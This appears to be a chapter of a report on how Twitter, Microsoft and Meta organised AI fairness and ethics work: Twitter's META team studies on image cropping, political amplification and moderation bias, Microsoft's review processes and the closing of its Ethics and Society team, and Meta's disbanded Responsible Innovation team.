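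The engineers did not want the fairness team to go away. One said the engineers and the fairness team could have worked together more closely if the team had joined the project earlier. People who volunteer for such an interview probably care more about fairness than most engineers do. Fairness staff may also have done early work that the engineers never saw, such as helping to write company policy on data.

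*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews. Ethics staff said that product teams often consulted them after training a model, which led to a rush to make changes before launch, if there was time to make any. Consultations at the idea stage went better because suggestions could still change the product's direction. One interviewee wondered why a team had "ended up going to ethics review so late in the game".

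A director at a big technology company, interviewed for an outsider's view, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He thought that a small team could not audit every product, and that fairness problems were rare because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Has practice moved earlier?

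In their review, Deng and colleagues contrast an early study, in which teams often neglected fairness when they first defined a problem, with several from 2024 and 2025. In the later studies, many teams checked the training data for bias and considered the effects on marginalised groups from the beginning. But companies still tended to consult users only after settling the core features. Fairness staff often had to fit into the product team's schedule, and some had time only for superficial checks. Deng and colleagues still list leaving fairness work until just before deployment, or even later, as one way it fails.

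Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, interviewed 21 experts and found that business constraints still shape how companies evaluate fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) found that checks were inconsistent and often improvised. Six participants treated fairness as negotiable, while four called it a core value. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) warns that the race to release generative AI may push careful review aside, and that companies often have a formal ethics review with little connection to their product decisions.

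None of this measures how often fairness teams join at each stage, so it is hard to know how much practice has changed. It does suggest that early involvement is still limited to particular teams and projects.

### Optional advice and required checkpoints

The lawyers in the 2022 interviews were also outside the product teams, but they got involved first because they had to review the engineers' requests for data. Being outside the product team was therefore not enough to make people late. The fairness team had no comparable checkpoint at that stage, so it depended on an invitation, which a product manager with a launch in six weeks has little reason to send.

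A separate team can sometimes get involved early without a checkpoint. Around 2020, Arathi Sethumadhavan led user research for Ethics and Society, a team of about 30 people at Microsoft. On The PolicyViz Podcast's *Episode #185*, Sethumadhavan said that ethics meant "being proactive" and described working with product teams from the first idea until after release. But the team worked closely with groups whose leaders had shown strong interest and formally agreed to take part. A fairness team that relies on willing partners can miss the products that most need it, even if it joins its partners' projects early.

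A required review would cover teams unwilling to seek one, but it has to happen early. If the only checkpoint is just before launch, the fairness team gets the power to demand changes when they are hardest to make. The job board could instead ask its engineers to explain in the data request which groups the old records barely cover and how they plan to address that. Nobody can examine every model that closely, so the company would also need a quick way to find the risky ones, such as the questionnaire Chowdhury described to Tech Brew.

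Checkpoints also slow down harmless projects, and staff under time pressure may learn to write whatever gets a form approved. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed already feared their work was becoming box-ticking. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews. The case for an early checkpoint is therefore inferred from how lawyers became involved, and none of these studies measured how much harm such a checkpoint prevents.

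### What to ask at the start

The lawyers got involved early, but their job was to decide whether the company could use the data, and that decision would not have helped the women on the job board. A lawyer could correctly approve the use of past clicks without learning that only five of the clicks on mechanic openings came from women.

The Microsoft team asked whom a synthetic-voice service might hurt, including people who would never be customers. The service could imitate a person after 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances. According to Sethumadhavan, the team consulted voice actors, who stood to lose work, and the company then added terms requiring its business customers to be transparent with the actors. It also vetted those customers before giving them access. The team advised against using a very realistic voice in some situations, even with a disclosure, because listeners might overestimate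 what the system could do. A lawyer might have raised some of these points, but probably not if asked only whether Microsoft had permission to use the recordings.

Asking questions early will not uncover every harm. One engineer interviewed by Yan and colleagues said it was "not rare" to detect another bias after deployment. The live test therefore needs early planning too. Before it starts, the job board can decide which groups to compare, how large a gap is too large, and who may switch the recommender off. If it waits until the results are in, the people making those decisions will already have a launch date to meet.

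## What did Twitter's dedicated team do, and what became of it?

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, or META, had the job of asking ethical questions about the company's models. It was unrelated to Facebook's owner, which took the name Meta in October 2021. The team's work is unusually well documented because it published detailed studies and its members talked to reporters before and after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022.

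### A team inside the engineering organisation

META, part of the engineering group Cortex, already existed when Twitter advertised for a director. Chowdhury joined in early 2021, when Twitter hired the staff of Parity AI, a start-up she had founded about two months earlier to help companies audit their models.

In April 2021 Twitter announced a company-wide programme called Responsible ML, led by its META team. The team was made up of engineers, researchers and data scientists, and it led a working group that included people from trust and safety and the product teams. The announcement did not mention lawyers, but in an undated job advertisement, *META AI Risk and Security Lead*, Twitter asked for experience working with legal and compliance staff. META also had its own product lead, Jutta Williams, who had worked at Google and Facebook, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research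 right*.

Chowdhury told Tech Brew that the team regularly met some of the most senior people in the company. She had looked for an employer that offered that kind of access and measured success by more than user numbers and revenue. She said she would be disappointed if her job were only to publish papers, because academics could do that too, and that a team inside the company had a responsibility to change the product. Twitter was more cautious in its own announcement, warning that the results might not always lead to visible changes.

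### Ranking the models by risk

Chowdhury's questionnaire was the first step in deciding which models to examine. A model's owner answered questions about it, and the answers determined whether it was classed as high, medium or low risk. META would then work with the people who ran the model to test it for the problems the answers had raised. In mid-2021 the team was still going through Twitter's list of models and interviewing their owners.

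A small team could cover many models this way, but the grade depended on what the owners knew. An owner who had never thought about dialects could honestly report no problem with them and get a low grade. Twitter's advertisement for a risk lead described a more formal system, with standard assessments, software to automate parts of them and an annual report on model risk. The lead would have to make sure that teams dealt with the harms found in the assessments, but the advertisement did not mention any power to stop a release. Other engineers were building the Responsible ML workbench, a set of tools for product teams to assess their own models.

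It is unclear how many models went through the whole process. The team's published studies show much more about what it did.

### Why Twitter's first test of image cropping found nothing

Twitter began using a machine-learning model to crop photos in 2018. The model predicted where in a picture people would look first, and the crop centred on that point. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company had tested the model for bias before launch. The testers put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face the model picked, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias.

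In September 2020 Twitter users began posting examples in which the model picked the lighter-skinned of two people. Others complained that it focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. So users found the problem before META did. On October 1 Twitter promised to analyse the model again and to rely less on automatic cropping.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test with photos of celebrities, using 10,000 random pairs for each comparison. The first two authors belonged to META and the third to another research team at Twitter. The model picked women over men about 58 percent of the time and white people over black people about 54 percent of the time, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). It picked the white person more often in pairs of women (57 percent) than in pairs of men (52 percent).

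The first test may have missed this because it was too small. A model that picks white faces 54 percent of the time would pick 108 in 200 trials, on average, instead of 100. A model with no preference would produce a result at least that lopsided more than a quarter of the time, so the testers could not have distinguished the skew from luck. With 10,000 trials, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The two tests probably also used different photos, which could have affected the results.

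The four-fifths rule would not have flagged the racial disparity either. The model selected Black people 46 percent of the time and white people 54 percent, an adverse impact ratio of 0.85. The ratio for men compared with women was 0.72, so an engineer who relied on the rule would have concluded that the model disadvantaged only men.

Yee and colleagues also looked for causes. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over black men reversed, and the preference for white women shrank. The background of the combined picture seemed to matter. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. An outsider who tested the model on a plain white background found that it favoured black faces. The researchers called this explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the disparity.

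They were more confident about a second cause, which they called argmax bias. The algorithm always cropped around the single highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.80 and the other 0.79, every post of the picture would be cropped around the first, so a tiny difference in scores could decide who appeared in thousands of previews.

Testing did not support the complaint about women's bodies as users had described it. In a sample of 100 photos of each sex, chosen because they were likely to show the problem, about 3% of crops missed the head, and those centred on details such as the number on a sports shirt. But Yee and colleagues pointed out that people who see a woman's photo cropped to her chest don't know that the algorithm had picked out a number. They argued that equal selection rates would not solve this problem, because a model can't account for what a picture means to the person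 posting it. They recommended that Twitter stop using the model.

Twitter began showing standard-shaped photos in full to a small group of users in March 2021 and to everyone in May, the month it published the study. It had already committed to a change in October 2020, before the researchers had collected their photos. The complaints had given the product team as much reason to investigate as they gave META. A lawyer would have had less reason, since it is hard to name a US discrimination law that covers photo cropping. META's contribution was to explain why Twitter should not simply correct the model and keep using it.

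### Paying outsiders to look for bias

META published the cropping code along with the study in May 2021, and that summer it offered prizes for finding further bias in the model. Companies had long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and Chowdhury, who had trained as an ethical hacker, applied the same idea to algorithms. According to Platformer, the winning entry showed that the model favoured faces that were slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with light or warm-coloured skin. Other prize-winners found that the model disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script.

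The staff study had compared two races and two sexes, so it could not have found bias relating to age, weight or script. The competition helped identify what to compare, a problem that statistical skill does not solve. It had no obvious effect on the product because Twitter had already stopped using the model for most photos, which also made the model a fairly safe choice for a first competition. A company lawyer would normally have reasons to advise against paying strangers to document the company's faults, and a product team gains little from studying a feature it has just replaced.

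Yee and colleagues had drawn on Sasha Costanza-Chock's work on design. Costanza-Chock called the release of the algorithm a step forward but said companies also needed internal "bias and harms teams", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

### Political amplification

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of its users with the old feed, which showed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to find out which politicians benefited from ranking. They studied tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and defined amplification as follows:

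amplification = (share of users with the ranked feed who saw the tweets ÷ share of users with the old feed who saw them) − 1

A party's amplification is 100 percent if 2 percent of users with the ranked feed saw its tweets and 1 percent of users with the old feed did. In Canada, amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. The main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

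Individual politicians on the right, however, did not gain significantly more than those on the left. This is compatible with the party-level result because a party's reach counts each person once, even if that person sees several of its politicians. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. With the old feed, the two politicians in each party reach different people, so each party reaches 200. If ranking shows both of one party's politicians to the same 200 people, that party still reaches 200, while the other party reaches 400 if its politicians are shown to two separate groups.

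The comparison was imperfect because users with the old feed still saw tweets that other people had found through ranking and passed on. This probably made the measured effects smaller than the real ones. The study also could not explain the difference. Chowdhury and Williams told Platformer that the cause might lie in the algorithm or in politicians' behavior. For example, if right-wing politicians wrote tweets that drew more replies, the models might have ranked those tweets higher because of the replies. Chowdhury did not want Twitter to engage in "social engineering of people's voices", so even if the cause had been known, the remedy might not have been obvious. There is no sign that Twitter changed its ranking because of the study.

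This is the clearest example of a question that other teams had little reason to ask. Twitter had collected the data since 2016 and used comparisons between the two groups to improve its ranking. Product managers don't normally have targets for the relative reach of political parties, and lawyers would have struggled to find a discrimination law that applied. Staff who dealt with governments might have wanted the answer, since politicians had argued about the subject for years, but they would have needed researchers to produce it and might have preferred to keep it private.

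### Who gets the attention

META's next large study worked around missing demographic data by measuring how unevenly attention was spread across all authors. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) counted the views, likes, replies and other responses that more than 100 million authors received on their August 2021 tweets.

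They borrowed their measures from research on income. The best known is the Gini index, which is the average difference between two people's incomes divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone gets the same and close to 1 if one person gets nearly everything. On Twitter it was above 0.95 for every kind of response, and the top 1 percent of authors received more than 70 percent of the responses of each kind.

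Much of this would happen without any algorithm, because people choose to follow celebrities. The more useful finding was that views were more concentrated for recommended tweets from accounts a user did not follow than for tweets from accounts the user did follow. The two sources were about equally unequal among authors with very many followers, but recommendations were much more unequal among authors with few. A feature that might have introduced unknown authors to new readers therefore did so for only a small fraction of those authors.

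Lazovich and colleagues judged the share going to the top 1 percent the most practical measure, because it was easy to understand and differed clearly between algorithms. They planned to build it into tools for product teams and the company's A/B tests. It is unclear whether they finished, and the study does not report any change to the recommendations. In this case a product team did have a commercial reason to investigate, since people who feel nobody sees their tweets may lose trust in the service. Lawyers had little reason to, because authors with few followers are not a legally protected group.

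A measure of inequality that ignores demographic groups can miss discrimination. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters in practice. Lazovich had left Twitter by then. The researchers used 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 people whose accounts they could link to US voter records. For each day, they calculated inequality across the whole population and between demographic groups.

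On days when likes and retweets were more concentrated, the average gaps between groups also tended to be larger. The correlation was as high as 0.61 for single characteristics such as race, and 0.78 for combinations such as race and sex. It was weaker for the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, which is often the gap that matters most, and it was not significant for political affiliation alone. The Gini index, which measures this concentration, could serve as a rough warning when a company has no demographic data, but these correlations do not prove that reducing it would help any particular group.

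### The moderation model and dialect

Twitter used one of its moderation models to find English tweets that were unpleasant but did not break the rules. The model gave each tweet a score between 0 and 1, and if the score was too high, Twitter did not recommend the tweet to people who did not follow its author. Followers could still see it.

Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, studied which harmless tweets the model wrongly limited. They took tweets that human reviewers had already judged, picked out the model's mistakes, and trained a second, very simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether the first model would wrongly limit it. They then read through the 350 words, out of a vocabulary of 6,313, that best predicted a mistake. They did not start by guessing which groups were most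 likely to suffer, as most researchers do, because people tend to overlook groups they know little about.

The list included "gay", "muslim" and "black", as well as slurs that the groups they once insulted now use among themselves. It also included "racist", which often appears when somebody objects to abuse, and some swear words that can have a purely grammatical role in African-American English. The researchers give the example of "I saw his ass at the store yesterday", where "his ass" just means "him". They had found signs of a dialect problem without recording anyone's race or using software to guess it.

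The mistakes probably came partly from how Twitter collected its training data. Abusive tweets are rare, so Twitter searched for them, and the model saw too few harmless tweets that contained the same words. Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the keywords and trained the model again. For each keyword, they measured how often the model gave a higher score to an abusive tweet without the word than to a harmless tweet with it. The gap between the best and worst keywords fell from about 32 percentage points to 26, and the model's overall accuracy fell very slightly. But the results for some keywords got worse, and the researchers could not find out why. They described the gains in fairness as minimal.

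The study does not say whether Twitter adopted the new version. Its method treated the human reviewers' judgements as correct, so if reviewers had misread a dialect the same way the model did, the mistake would not have appeared on the list. The method was also less likely to find problems outside the United States and Britain, where most people who tweet in English live.

The people who ran the model could have done this study, since it used tweets they had already collected and labelled. They had reason to reduce errors in general, but not to ask whose tweets the errors affected. A lawyer had even less reason to ask, because nobody had obviously broken a law and Twitter had not removed any tweets.

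The list of 350 words also included "republican", "conservative", "liberal" and "socialist". The researchers left the study of political bias for later work, but the team did not last much longer.

### The end of the team

Platformer warned in November 2021 that teams like META were fragile and could quickly lose the favour of senior managers. According to The Quint, Chowdhury told Wired that Twitter put the team's work on hold in 2022, while Musk's purchase of the company was pending. "We were told, in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat," she said, according to Futurism.

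Some staff responded by publishing what they could. About three weeks before the takeover, the team released a paper on bias in moderation without waiting for peer review, and several others followed, according to Business Insider India, which drew on interviews in Wired. One former employee said they had known they needed to publish before the deal closed. Rappler reported that in April 2021 Twitter had promised a fairness assessment of its home timeline within months. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* came out in November 2022. Twitter did not generally record its users' race, so the study compared the visibility of US counties with different racial make-ups.

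On November 4, 2022, about a week after Musk took charge, Twitter fired much of its full-time workforce by email, the Associated Press reported (Ortutay and O'Brien 2022). Chowdhury was among those fired. Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager at META, wrote that "the team is gone", according to Gizmodo. Staff later told Wired that one member had kept their job. Fortune (2023) dates the end of the team to a few days before the mass layoffs, but members' posts from the time suggest that the team was cut as part of those layoffs.

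Chowdhury believed that politics had played a part. She spoke of "a lot of ideology and misunderstanding" about ethics teams, which some people saw as part of a liberal agenda, according to the Berkman Klein Center. She had just lost her job, so she was not a neutral source. Musk was also cutting costs across the company, and he laid off many people whose work had nothing to do with ethics. If Musk did think the team was politically biased, its best-known finding, that Twitter's algorithm favoured the right, was an odd reason to think so. Former employees said the team had also been doing new research on political bias, which might have helped Twitter avoid unfairly penalising some viewpoints.

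### X since the takeover

Musk renamed the company X in 2023. It is unclear who, if anyone, does comparable work there in 2026. EU law requires the company to assess some of the risks its systems create, so some employees presumably do at least part of the job, but complying would not require a team like META.

Such work is still needed because the ranking system has changed a lot. X started moving to an algorithm based on Grok, an AI model, in October 2025. A month later it began ranking the feed of accounts that users follow, according to news reports cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026). Findings about Twitter in 2020 and 2021 may therefore be a poor guide to what X's users see now.

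Outside researchers have continued to study the platform. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) measured how unevenly X's recommendations spread exposure among accounts that users did not follow during that year's US presidential election. The average Gini index was above 0.45, and exposure was most uneven for right-leaning users. Huszár and colleagues asked a different question, since a feed can concentrate on a few accounts without favouring either political side. Outsiders can't easily repeat their study because it depended on a control group that only the company could create.

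### Would Twitter have done the work without META?

The political study and the moderation study used data that Twitter's engineers already had, but somebody had to be paid to ask a different question of it. That is good evidence for giving people this job, but weaker evidence for where in the company they should work. META was part of the engineering organisation, and two of its studies had co-authors from elsewhere, so a few researchers in the ranking group with the same freedom might have produced similar work.

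The team also worked under unusually good conditions. Chowdhury chose Twitter partly because its leaders had responded well to the cropping complaints, and a less open company might have hired the same people and kept their findings secret. The published studies may also not be typical of the team's work. A risk assessment that persuaded an engineer to drop a harmful input would probably not have become a paper, so the public record could make META look better at research than at changing products. By the standard Chowdhury set in 2021, that record contains one clear success, the end of automatic cropping, and Twitter had promised most of that change before she arrived.

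The layoffs are just as hard to interpret. A new owner could dismiss almost all the fairness specialists at once because they were grouped in one team. But Twitter also dismissed much of the rest of its staff that day, so specialists spread across the product teams might have fared no better. They might also have found it harder to publish, since the team's members could agree among themselves to get their last papers out before the sale.

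## Where have other platform companies put the work?

Twitter's fairness team was part of its engineering organisation. Other companies have put the work in a central office within legal or corporate affairs, in a research group, in a separate operational team that helps product teams with their projects, or in the product teams themselves. Large companies often combine these. Microsoft had all four for several years and still has three.

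Microsoft is an unusual platform company. In a memo to the legal and corporate affairs staff about a reorganisation, its president, Brad Smith (2021), distinguished technologies that customers use to make things, such as cloud computing, from those that match supply with demand, such as app stores, web search, social network feeds and online marketplaces. Microsoft has both kinds but concentrates on the first, so many of its reviews concern tools that other organisations will use on people Microsoft never deals with. Unlike Facebook, which can count who sees a job advertisement, Microsoft may never learn whom a customer's software has turned away.

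### An office in the legal department

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI maintains the company's internal rules for AI, called the Responsible AI Standard, and reviews the most sensitive uses. Smith's memo is the best evidence of where Microsoft placed this work in 2021. The responsible AI team was already in Smith's department, in a group that also handled broadband, accessibility and university relations. Smith moved the team to Privacy and Regulatory Affairs, under the chief privacy officer, Julie Brill, together with the digital safety and accessibility compliance teams.

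Smith expected many new technology laws and wanted Microsoft to be able to comply with each one on the day it took effect. The department would deal with regulators and coordinate the response, while engineering and other teams would be directly responsible for a huge amount of the work. This plan left little room for a third group between the people who wrote the rules and the people who built the products. Microsoft closed such a group less than two years later.

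Most of the company's lawyers worked elsewhere in the same department. One general counsel led those who supported the engineering and sales groups, and another led those who handled litigation, intellectual property and competition. A fairness specialist in Brill's group therefore worked alongside people who prepared for regulation rather than those who defended the company in court, though all of them ultimately answered to Smith.

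It is less clear whom the office reports to now. Microsoft states in an undated article, *Responsible AI*, that the office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". But in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company says only that the board's environmental, social and public policy committee regularly hears about the programme's progress and gives guidance. The two statements agree if "reports into" means that the office reports its progress to the board, which is more likely than directors managing its staff day to day. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, signed the 2025 report's foreword with Teresa Hutson, who in 2021 had taken over the group that the responsible AI team was leaving. The shared signature is only weak evidence that the team has moved again.

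An ethics team that works closely with the lawyers can more easily get answers from the rest of the company. When the European Union's AI Act banned certain practices, such as social scoring, from February 2025, Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions to find out whether any system already on the market might break the new rules. Experts read the answers and followed up where something was unclear. Microsoft then added the questions to the software that teams use to register new systems. The Ethics and Society team worked with groups whose leaders wanted its help, and it would have struggled to get answers from other groups. Even teams with no interest in ethics will answer questions when they face a legal deadline, though only the questions that the law raises.

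### From the first form to the release decision

Microsoft divides the work on a new rule among several groups. The Office of Responsible AI decides which rule to write next in response to new laws, product plans, incidents and the results of earlier reviews. It drafts the rule with researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff. Meanwhile, a separate responsible AI engineering team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions. Both groups explain the rule to engineers before it takes effect.

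Other employees, called responsible AI champions, apply the rules inside the product groups. Microsoft started the programme in 2020 and later added more senior roles. Each division now has a corporate vice president who is accountable for its compliance and a division lead who runs the process. The champions advise the people who build AI systems and review their impact assessments. A champion probably knows the product much better than anyone in the central office, but works in the same division as the people whose assessments they review.

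According to the article on Microsoft's internal projects, engineers register a system in a central tool during the design phase, describe it and name the champion who will review it. Their answers determine which further checks apply. Before release, they must give much more detail, including the amount and kinds of data the system uses, the harms it might cause and what they have done about them. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams examine projects that are sensitive or use generative AI.

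The job board whose old records held only five women's clicks on mechanic openings would have had an early checkpoint under this system, but it might not have been enough. The detailed questions about data come with the release assessment, when collecting better records would mean a long delay. Catching the problem earlier would depend largely on whether the champion, who can join at the design stage, asked how many women were in the data.

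Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features to the central reviewers before release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). That is about ten every working day. To handle this volume, Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions about each project and automatically sends them the requirements that fit their answers. Like Chowdhury's questionnaire at Twitter, this system depends on what project owners notice, though Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting. The number of reviews measures the system's reach, but not how many products changed as a result.

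A smaller programme deals with what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. It has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 in the latest year. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

These criteria would probably catch a recommender that hid job openings from women. A moderation model that limited harmless posts in one dialect twice as often as in another is a less clear case, because someone would have to decide whether limiting a post restricts free expression enough to count. Twitter's cropping algorithm would probably have met none of the three criteria. It did a very small harm to many people. This kind of harm is common on platforms and hard to catch with criteria based on how severely each person is harmed.

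### How much of this is fairness work?

Microsoft's programme covers more subjects than a fairness team does. Over 30 percent of the latest year's Sensitive Uses cases concerned AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) or similar systems. That year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite Microsoft's Standard, adding rules for agents and a policy on emotional attachment to chatbots. Microsoft said in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that some of its most rigorous measures applied to systems with the greatest hacking abilities.

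Fairness is still one of the six principles behind the Standard, and "fair representation of people" is among the subjects of the tests that Microsoft runs centrally. But the teams that developed its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, named violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. They tested the first model without filters, then turned on filters for prompts and pictures and tried to get past them. In a final check on child safety, they noticed that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce unrequested pictures of children. They made the filter stricter, although it would now block some harmless pictures.

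This careful work shows what product staff can do when they know which harm to look for. After the first model's launch, they also built their own testing platform and used it on the second model alongside the central tests. A fairness analyst would also have asked, for example, whether the model draws nurses as women and judges as white men. The central tests may have covered that, but a product team that relies on them for it has less reason to learn how to test for such stereotypes itself.

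Some fairness work now goes by other names. Microsoft reports extensive work to improve AI in languages underrepresented in training data, including a public ranking of speech recognition systems that at first covered 39 African languages. This work is valuable, but it does little to show gaps between speakers of the same language.

### Why Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team took its final form in about April 2018, inside the company's cloud and AI business. Its staff included engineers, designers, project managers and user researchers. Sethumadhavan told The PolicyViz Podcast that the team held "community juries", at which product teams heard from people their technology might affect. For the synthetic-voice service, the researchers also interviewed people with speech impairments, who could benefit from it, and tested how to tell listeners that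 a voice was artificial. The team created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine possible harms.

Microsoft's team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. The company cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it on March 6, 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Most of the people who left in October moved to other jobs in the company. The October cut was a more important decision than the March layoffs that made the news, which affected only a handful of people.

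John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained that decision in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products could do to society. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures remained the same, but told staff that the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would happen inside the product teams.

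Microsoft gave the second reason in its public statement but did not mention the pressure. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and it praised the closed team's "trailblazing work". Both explanations may be true. A company in a hurry could sincerely believe that specialists are more useful inside the product teams, where they cause less delay. But specialists who move there come under the same pressure to ship, and often report to a manager whose success depends on the launch.

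Critics judged Microsoft more harshly. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, suggested that the company must have wondered whether it could focus too much on AI ethics. One former employee told Platformer that people would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them how. An employee said that closing the team had put the business and the public at risk. These employees had lost their jobs or colleagues, but the work they described was real, and someone else had to take it over.

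Other Microsoft staff have taken over some of the team's work. By 2026, policy, engineering and research staff were jointly maintaining guidance that turns the Standard into instructions for engineers, and more than 3,000 engineers had attended training sessions on threats to AI agents. This answers the complaint that nobody could apply the principles. It is less clear who does the other half of the team's job, finding affected people whom no rule mentioned yet. Part of that work has also continued, since Microsoft has designed some products with communities in East Africa and South Asia and holds workshops with teenagers.

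For its last big project, in 2022, the team tested Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written prompts. A prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. In a memo, the team warned that this threatened artists' income and could damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to people who searched for that artist's name.

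Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October, the same month it cut the team. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. The team had put its warning partly in terms of bad publicity, as some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had learned to do, and someone else decided how to respond.

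### Research groups at Google and Microsoft

A research group can choose its own questions and publish what it finds, so it is better than most teams at discovering harms that nobody has asked about. But product teams don't have to act on its papers, and the papers may embarrass the employer. Platformer reports that Google fired Timnit Gebru, a researcher in ethical AI, in 2020 after she criticised large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, in a paper. Several of her department's leaders left in the uproar that followed. In Platformer's view, the affair damaged Google's credibility on responsible AI.

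The episode shows how vulnerable such a group can be when its subject becomes important to the business. The paper was about large language models, which became hugely popular, and so very important to Google, within two years of the firing.

Microsoft has tied some of its research more closely to the people who write rules and build tools. Its Aether committee, which draws on experts from across the company, advises senior leaders, the Office of Responsible AI and engineers on new problems. Microsoft Research's Sociotechnical Alignment Center studies whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a test of fairness towards religious groups might count how often a chatbot refuses to tell jokes about them. A chatbot that refused every joke would get a perfect score, even if it treated the groups very differently in ordinary conversation.

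The center found serious problems of this kind in common measures used in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and in tests where one AI model grades another. In 2026 Microsoft built on the center's work in ASSERT, a free tool that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests an engineer can run. Researchers influenced products by changing the tests, without persuading each product team to read a paper. This works best for questions that a test can settle. It does not help researchers argue that the company should build a certain product much more slowly or not at all.

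### Meta moves from a central team to separate issues

Meta had a Responsible Innovation team of more than 20 people, including ethicists, who examined ethical concerns about its products. The team seems to have started after the 2016 US presidential election. In 2021 a Facebook vice president, Margaret Gould Stewart, wrote publicly about why the team made her optimistic. Meta disbanded the team in 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

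Its best-known work is its advice that Facebook Dating should not let users filter people by race. No fairness metric would have revealed a problem, because the filter would have worked exactly as users set it. As with dating recommendations, a US lawyer would have had trouble finding a law against it. A product manager might have noticed that some users wanted the filter and that rival apps would gain if Facebook refused. It took somebody with a broader job to ask how the filter would affect the people it hid.

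Meta said that most of the team's members would do similar work in other departments and that the work would become more "issue-specific". A reasonable case for this is that people who spend years on, say, teenagers' safety will learn more about it than an ethicist who advises on a different product every month, and can build their own tools and data. But a company has to know about an issue before it can assign people to it. PC Gamer's writer thought that Meta needed more ethicists at every level, pointing to its record on misinformation, the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the well-being of teenage girls. That record is a reason for more effort, but it doesn't show that a central team would have used that effort better.

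A few months later, Meta described how it organised related work in written answers to questions that Senator Chris Coons had asked after a hearing in April 2021 (Meta, 2023). The company said that it placed "integrity" teams, whose job is to limit abusive and misleading content, inside the groups that build its apps. These teams advised the developers and took part in developing the apps. Many changes also went through an Integrity Review, in which people from several departments assessed a proposal before launch.

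Coons also asked about a report that Facebook had no team specifically studying how its ranking systems spread misinformation. Meta replied that it did not regard misinformation as a problem for a single team. A central integrity group helped build the technology, policy staff wrote the rules, and thousands of reviewers examined posts. Meta counted 40,000 people in safety and security, about 2,000 times the size of the team it had just disbanded. Most of them, however, had a different task from that team's. Reviewers who remove threats do necessary work, but they don't compare how the ranking system treats different groups of users.

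Meta's choice of metric points to the same gap. It told Coons that its main measure of harmful content, both internally and publicly, was prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. For hate speech, this was about 0.02 percent in the third quarter of 2022. Suppose that speakers of one language account for 5 percent of all views and that 0.2 percent of their views are of hate speech. The overall figure would still be 0.02 percent if the rate for everyone else were about 0.01 percent. The first group would see hate speech about 19 times as often, and a team with a target for overall prevalence might never notice.

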